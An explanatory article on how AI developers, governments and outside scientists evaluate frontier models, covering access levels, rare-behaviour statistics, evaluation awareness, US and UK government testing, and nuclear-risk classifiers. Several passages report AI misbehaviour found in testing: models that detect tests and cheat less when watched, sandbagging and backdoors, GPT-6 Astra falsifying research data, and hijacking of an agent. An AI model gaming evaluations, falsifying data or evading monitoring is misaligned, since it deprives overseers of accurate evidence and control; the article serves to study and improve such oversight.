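# Partnerships between AI developers, governments and scientists to evaluate AI models

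## What these partnerships are and why they are proposed

In an AI evaluation partnership, a developer (a company that trains AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek) lets outsiders test its models or inspect how it manages their risks. The outsiders come from government institutes, universities, nonprofits and specialist testing firms. Most of these partnerships concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Many involve pre-deployment testing, done before the public can use a model. Britain and the United States founded government institutes for this work in 2023. Eleven jurisdictions have taken a similar approach, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

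An evaluation is a structured test of a model. The evaluator gives the model a task, often many times, and a person or a program scores each attempt, or run. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Others measure what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously.

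Many evaluations matter only to a developer and its customers, but a few matter to everyone. These usually cover four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and mass persuasion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) interprets the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as covering the same four. For weapons, evaluators try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Loss of control means that models act against their developers' wishes in ways the developers cannot easily stop, such as disabling the software that monitors them. Mass persuasion means that models manipulate the beliefs of large numbers of people. In all four cases, much of the harm could fall on people who never used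 the model and have no contract with its maker.

### What each party holds

Developers, governments and outside scientists can each contribute something different to testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The developer has the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model), the computers to run it, the logs of what users have asked it, and staff who know how it was trained. It mostly lacks people legally allowed to know whether an answer about weapon design is correct. Governments employ those people, hold the classified knowledge, and can compel disclosure or forbid a release, but in most cases they do not have the model. Outside scientists bring methods, such as trials that compare people working with and without a model, and they have no product to sell.

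That last advantage is less secure than it looks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgement about methods and findings, and report the results, without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure provider. It adds two practical conditions: evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institutions must last. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper examined, researchers who designed the tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access had at most partial independence. A university team that relies on free credits from a developer is in much the same position.

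### Levels of access

How much outside evaluators can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. Charnock and colleagues divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time. Without access before release, evaluators can only test the commercial product. Its safeguards hide what the underlying model can do, limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for statistical analysis, and any harm may already have begun.

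Black-box access means that evaluators send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's internal workings. Under this arrangement, a developer may still show the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), switch off the filters, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. These extras let evaluators tell whether a model lacks a capability or is refusing to use it. A dangerous answer shows that the capability exists, but failure to get one is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and the result depends on how skilfully they prompt.

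Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to change the model. Evaluators may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each next fragment of text, so they can measure the likelihood of a dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. They may also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden. This gives a firmer upper bound on what the model could do if misused.

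White-box access gives evaluators full access to a model. They can read and alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and can retrain it towards any objective they choose. This lets them look for capabilities that prompting did not reveal and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to produce the most accurate assessments, but the evidence for this comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

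They bundle all this into three access levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. It supports basic assurance, finds mainly obvious vulnerabilities, and suits a minor update.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, such as how the developer ran its own tests. It supports targeted tests of capabilities and safeguards, and suits a model with a significant jump in capability.
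- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, including full internal test reports. It supports rigorous tests of the limits of a model's capability and checks on the developer's own claims, and suits cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 working days, which the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 gives them more. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a week or less in 2025. Developers also can't make up for shallow access by providing documentation. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is within developers' reach today, though they worked from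 public documents and may have missed private arrangements.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs on average, and that an evaluator always spots it. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.0001.

If a behaviour occurs once in every 10,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In 10,000 runs the chance is 63%. Reaching 95% takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 runs. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour takes roughly 3/p runs, where p is its probability per run. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 runs without an incident rule out only rates above about one in 330, at 95% confidence.

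*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the fact that real queries often outnumber test queries by orders of magnitude, so tests can miss failures even when their questions perfectly resemble real ones. For example, if a model produces a behaviour once in 10,000 tasks, it will do so about 100 times a day when it handles a million comparable tasks a day in public use.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to each of five small models that had gone through safety training. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The researchers warn that small samples "may provide a false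 sense of security".

Angell and colleagues' remedy requires access to the model's activations and the probabilities it assigns to its answers, so an evaluator with black-box access cannot use it. They shift the activations to make an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe version, so an answer 1,000 times more likely in the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of an answer. The average across all samples estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. With this method, called importance sampling, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

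It is not yet known whether the method would also work on a frontier model that works for hours with software tools. Related techniques are still immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of generating examples of rare behaviours in 21 cases, where the behaviours occurred at rates from one in ten down to one in 100,000. No training method from earlier work beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and then fine-tuning the model on them.

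### When a model recognises the test

The arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell the two apart, undermines that assumption. Suppose the model in the example never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the runs as tests, it misbehaves in one run in 20,000, and the evaluator needs about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of detecting the behaviour. If it recognises nine in ten, the evaluator needs about 300,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of runs will reveal the behaviour, and each extra clean run makes the evaluator more confident of a wrong answer. The evaluator does not usually know which case applies. More runs reduce the random error in an estimate but not the bias that evaluation awareness causes.

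Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing earns 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a group called Neo Research had found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

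Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that wrote that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Newer models may differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. With that sentence, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53%, down from 57%. The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

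*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readings in Anthropic's own audit also linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. It adds that Anthropic gave little indication of how those choices changed the models' behaviour.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models on a test of whether they respect warnings. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The difference seems to have come from what the models thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs in which they thought it was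 about resisting planted malicious instructions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, encountered both problems, rare behaviour and awareness of being tested, when it spent three days testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, records that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, but a sample of that size would have had only about a 16% chance of catching Astra even once. Astra also wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% or 50.6% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial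 evidence about the model either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

More of the same testing would not have fixed either assessment, but different access might help. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This method requires white-box access. Because the researchers had built the behaviour themselves, it is not yet clear how well the method works on a model that acquired it in ordinary training.

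### The case for cooperation, and the worries

Nature's editorial *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* (December 2024) argued that the safest and best results will come when academic and industry scientists oversee the technology together. Charnock and colleagues give more practical reasons. Outsiders may bring methods that a developer's staff lack, so they can catch dangers the staff missed and, with enough time, correct false alarms. Customers and governments also have more reason to believe a safety claim that someone else has checked, particularly if the developer could not choose which results to show.

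*A five-step roadmap* would extend these partnerships to governments and civil society. It argues, partly on economic grounds, that better evidence speeds up policy decisions and that similar tests across countries cost companies less. How much access outside evaluators should have is still unsettled. Some proponents want embedded assessments, in which evaluators have nearly the same access as employees, and some want the law to require outside evaluation.

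Critics and proponents name much the same dangers. Evaluators who rely on a developer for access, computing credits or fees may soften their findings to keep them. This is one form of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Confidentiality terms may keep the public from seeing the findings it most needs. An evaluator who works for several developers may leak one company's technical secrets to another, which Charnock and colleagues consider unlikely but take seriously. Outside testing takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the tested version is never released. A short black-box test that finds no problems may persuade governments and the public that a model is safe, even if the test had little chance of finding the danger.

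## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Government testers don't depend on developers for money, because taxpayers fund them, but they still depend on developers for access to models. Neither Britain nor the US federal government legally requires companies to hand over a frontier model before its release, so both test by voluntary agreement.

The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name uses "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's British counterpart is UK AISI.

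### What the American agreements provide

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, under President Joe Biden. The agreements gave the centre's staff access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

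CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes the main terms of the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release and do research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators with security clearances can ask questions whose answers are secret. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which regularly gives feedback.

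Developers decide for themselves what to do about the findings. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in autumn 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported voluntary work with the American and British institutes to strengthen their safeguards. According to OpenAI, CAISI staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. When they combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, about half of their attempts to take over the computer it was using succeeded. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

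By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that had not yet been released. The total doesn't indicate how thorough the evaluations were, because a quick check of a commercial product and a long classified test each count as one. CAISI also tests Chinese models, without agreements of this kind. In its announcement, NIST did not promise to publish results, and within weeks the White House had become involved in the question of publication.

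### Executive Order 14409

In late May 2026 the White House seemed ready to sign an order on frontier AI and had invited executives from the top companies to watch, but it abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes to the testing provisions. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult.

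The full text is in the Federal Register, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up the following process:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA is the American signals-intelligence agency, and CISA helps to defend civilian networks.
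2. The agencies set a threshold on that benchmark. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, among them the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property rules apply to the officials who handle it.
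5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public release may come later. Partners get the model first because a model good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first. If banks and utilities can use it before criminals do, they have time to find and patch their own flaws. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. He also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

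Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the EU Code's 20. But the American figure is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week. It could also offer nothing, because the order contains no penalty for not taking part. Section 3 ends by specifying that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process, although CAISSI could still test it under its own agreements.

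Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass it, but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It also points out that the order contains no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can check whether a company was rightly given or denied that status.

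The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The public would also be unable to see the tests, since they would be classified, but the plan would at least separate the people who check the standard from those who apply it.

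Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August and begun talks about what to do next. The White House called in OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to review it, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). CBS News reported in September that the government still had not published the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what participating developers have promised or what happens when a developer disagrees with the NSA's decision.

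### Pressure behind the voluntary system

The administration also began intervening directly in releases within two weeks of the order. In June it blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, and it restored access only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The block applied to foreign users. A speaker in the House of Lords complained on 16 June that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

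Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI said it would comply by limiting new models to trusted partners.

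Before these interventions, developers chose their own early users, Anthropic through a programme called Project Glasswing and OpenAI through one called Daybreak. The Next Web reported that the government would now have to approve both companies' lists of early users. A White House official told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily and denied that the government approves releases.

The official's description fits the text of the order, which creates no licensing requirement, but it fits the June events less well. A company that has just lost its foreign customers at short notice has strong reasons to agree to the next request, even if participation is officially voluntary. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that Washington has been using economic coercion to reclaim control of frontier AI, with little talk of regulation. One of its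 examples is the government's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models.

Developers under pressure may give testers more than they otherwise would. But if the government can act on a test result without publishing the result or its rules, developers and the public cannot tell a justified restriction from an arbitrary one.

### What Britain's access produced

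Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so UK AISI lacks this kind of power over the companies whose models it tests. It can offer them expertise. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. He argued that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products.

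The British and American institutes at first did some of their work together. In late 2024 they ran joint pre-deployment tests of two models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyber skills and the ability to write software and do AI research. The American team gave o1 40 publicly available hacking exercises. It solved 45% of them, four more exercises than the best of the earlier models used for comparison, which solved 35%. The exercises were short puzzles, each with a hidden piece of text that proves it has been solved. They did not show whether a model could combine many such steps into an attack.

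UK AISI later built simulations to find out, including a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May, a version saved later in the model's development completed it in six of ten.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to show how often it succeeds. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. With six successes, it is about 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. The two results alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

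They are much stronger evidence about the danger. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finishes all 32 in three of ten attempts would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. To finish in six of ten attempts, it would need 98.4%. So on long tasks a small gain in reliability at each step can double the success rate. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and a model can often retry one that fails, but the direction of the effect is the same. An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. Five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success if each has a 30% chance, and a 99% chance if each has a 60% chance. On a real network, though, a failed first attempt may alert the defenders, so a simulation cannot show how often the attack would work in practice.

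Longer records show the trend more clearly. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's introduction to UK AISI's first review of trends, reported that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the length nearly triples in a year.

The result of such a test also depends on how much computing power the evaluator uses, because a model with more of it can reason for longer and make more attempts. In a July 2026 briefing, summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), UK AISI warned that low-budget evaluations can make models look less capable than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Evaluators should report the test's budget with any cyber score, because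 a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might spend more on an attack than an institute spent on the test.

The Mythos evaluation brought UK AISI attention abroad. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said that many other countries wanted to learn from it, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June a minister told the Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, and had used that access to identify risks.

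The public learns more about this access for some models than for others. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested. This policy protects commercial secrets and perhaps encourages companies to cooperate, but it also means that Parliament may first learn from a journalist that a developer has stopped sharing its models.

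### Who tests first

In September 2026, UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest cyber model. This was reportedly the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete added that UK AISI still received some of the world's most capable models before release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

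A probable reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model from an American company. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

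A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so the request itself is fairly well established. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. It is less certain that the request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said publicly only that the model was available to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek retelling of Politico's report, describes the companies as having to choose between withholding models from one of the world's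 best-resourced government testers and risking the White House's anger.

The White House asked to review models first, which need not have prevented UK AISI from testing them before release. In the same month, the institute still tested a major model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. The institute misses its chance when the American review takes most of the time available, or when a developer releases a model to American partners while the institute is still waiting to test it.

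The American case for testing first is that each additional organisation that holds a powerful hacking model increases the risk of a leak. But a second team may find a danger that the first missed, and its tests are most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model. UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, so delaying the British tests may also deprive American officials of evidence. In its response, the British government made the broader point that "these risks do not stop at national borders".

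Within three weeks the US government had reversed its position. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. On 12 October he announced that ministers had been working with the US government and the developers to keep UK AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the talks took place at the United Nations General Assembly in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

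The institute was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not list all the other models, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out. So it is unclear exactly what Britain regained, or whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg's reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He was confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models, but he also said, in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

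The episode shows that UK AISI has a weakness that neither money nor skill can fix, because its agreements are with companies that answer to another government. A British law requiring tests before a model is sold in Britain would give the institute some leverage, but it would not cover a model that a developer offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

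CAISI works for the government that has power over the developers, but it has little money and has struggled to keep a leader. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026). In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

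By June the centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that several officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told it to stop. The centre would go on testing models and sharing results inside government. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought Executive Order 14409 duplicated CAISSI's work by giving it to a new group. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

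The chain of command also changed. In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026), Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce official said that Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage CAISSI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

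Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to suit the AI industry, or let politics decide questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that the administration sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights by treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. On this view, the arrangement's informality makes these risks worse, because a formal transfer would at least leave a record of who can overrule the evaluators.

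Others think that CAISSI could gain from being near the president. A small unit inside a standards institute can find a dangerous flaw and still have trouble getting anyone to act on it. Closer to Trump, it might gain prominence and perhaps funding. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be nearer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. That argument is reasonable after the June interventions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases, because if the White House is going to decide which organisations get a model, it is better for the people who tested the model to be present.

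The two readings are compatible, since a centre can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to tell the public what it found. So far the evidence for the loss is stronger. CAISI has stopped publishing, and no reported budget includes the hoped-for money. The halt came months before the reported staff moves, so those moves did not cause it, but Cairncross had a part in both. His office also took part in the request to limit GPT-5.6 and made the request about British testing. Under the executive order, the NSA must consult him about which models count as covered. One White House office therefore has a great deal of influence over tests whose value depends on people believing the results. If CAISI resumed publishing, including results that embarrass a developer or the administration, that would be good evidence against the critics. A larger budget would support the other side's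 claim, but it would not answer the worry about independence.

CAISSI's purpose has also become less clear. In September Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting the use of independent firms to vet their safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. One answer is that most hired evaluators lack access to classified knowledge. Another is that developers can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted, though on paper they can do the same to CAISSI because its agreements are also voluntary.

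The technical work is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), told the Associated Press that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world. The older way to test an agent on booking a flight is to check whether it booked the right one. But an agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still pass that check, so evaluators have to examine every step it took. This takes far more labour or computing power per run, which a $10 million budget has to cover along with everything else.

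In November 2026 New York became the first American state to start its own AI testing programme. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, and that a research centre at Binghamton University will run the programme on computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. Governor Kathy Hochul said the stakes were too high to take AI companies at their word. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so its scientists will have no access to unreleased models.

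## Testing for nuclear and biological weapons knowledge

For some questions, even full access to an unreleased model would not be enough, because evaluators also need specialist knowledge. A model can give a fluent answer about how part of a nuclear weapon works, but only someone who already knows how that part works can tell whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense.

### Why a developer can't grade the answers

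In the United States, most of the people who know how to design nuclear weapons work for the national laboratories or the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. They are not allowed to share weapon designs, which US law calls Restricted Data, with people who lack security clearances. The government has long held that a design is Restricted Data even if a private person worked it out without seeing a secret document. Under that interpretation, a developer that stored a model's correct answers about weapon design might be holding classified information unlawfully.

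Grading a model's answers can also reveal secrets. If a physicist with a security clearance marks 50 answers right or wrong, the developer learns which of them are true. The government can avoid this by testing the model in a classified setting, as CAISI's agreements allow. But then the developer may learn only that a problem exists, which makes it hard to fix.

Classified tests also need computers that may hold classified data. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services. A spokesperson said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that it was the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation to process such data. NNSA intends it for scientific work with AI and did not mention testing commercial models. The 2026 date shows how slowly such systems arrive. The agency's head,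 Brandon Williams, said in the same article that NNSA could no longer live with procurement cycles of five to seven years.

In biology, by contrast, scientists have published much of the relevant knowledge, so a developer can hire biologists to grade a model's answers. But papers convey facts better than they convey manual skill or the judgement to notice when an experiment is going wrong. To find out whether a model supplies that skill and judgement, evaluators have to watch people work in a laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

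### How NNSA shared a list without sharing secrets

Anthropic and NNSA began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. One pilot, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not publicly disclose the findings because the subject was sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

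After a year of this, the two began to build a classifier, a filter that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators. These distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
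2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

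With synthetic prompts, Anthropic did not have to show its users' conversations to NNSA, a nuclear weapons agency, and NNSA did not have to reveal classified material. Anthropic considered protecting both sides' information harder than the technical work.

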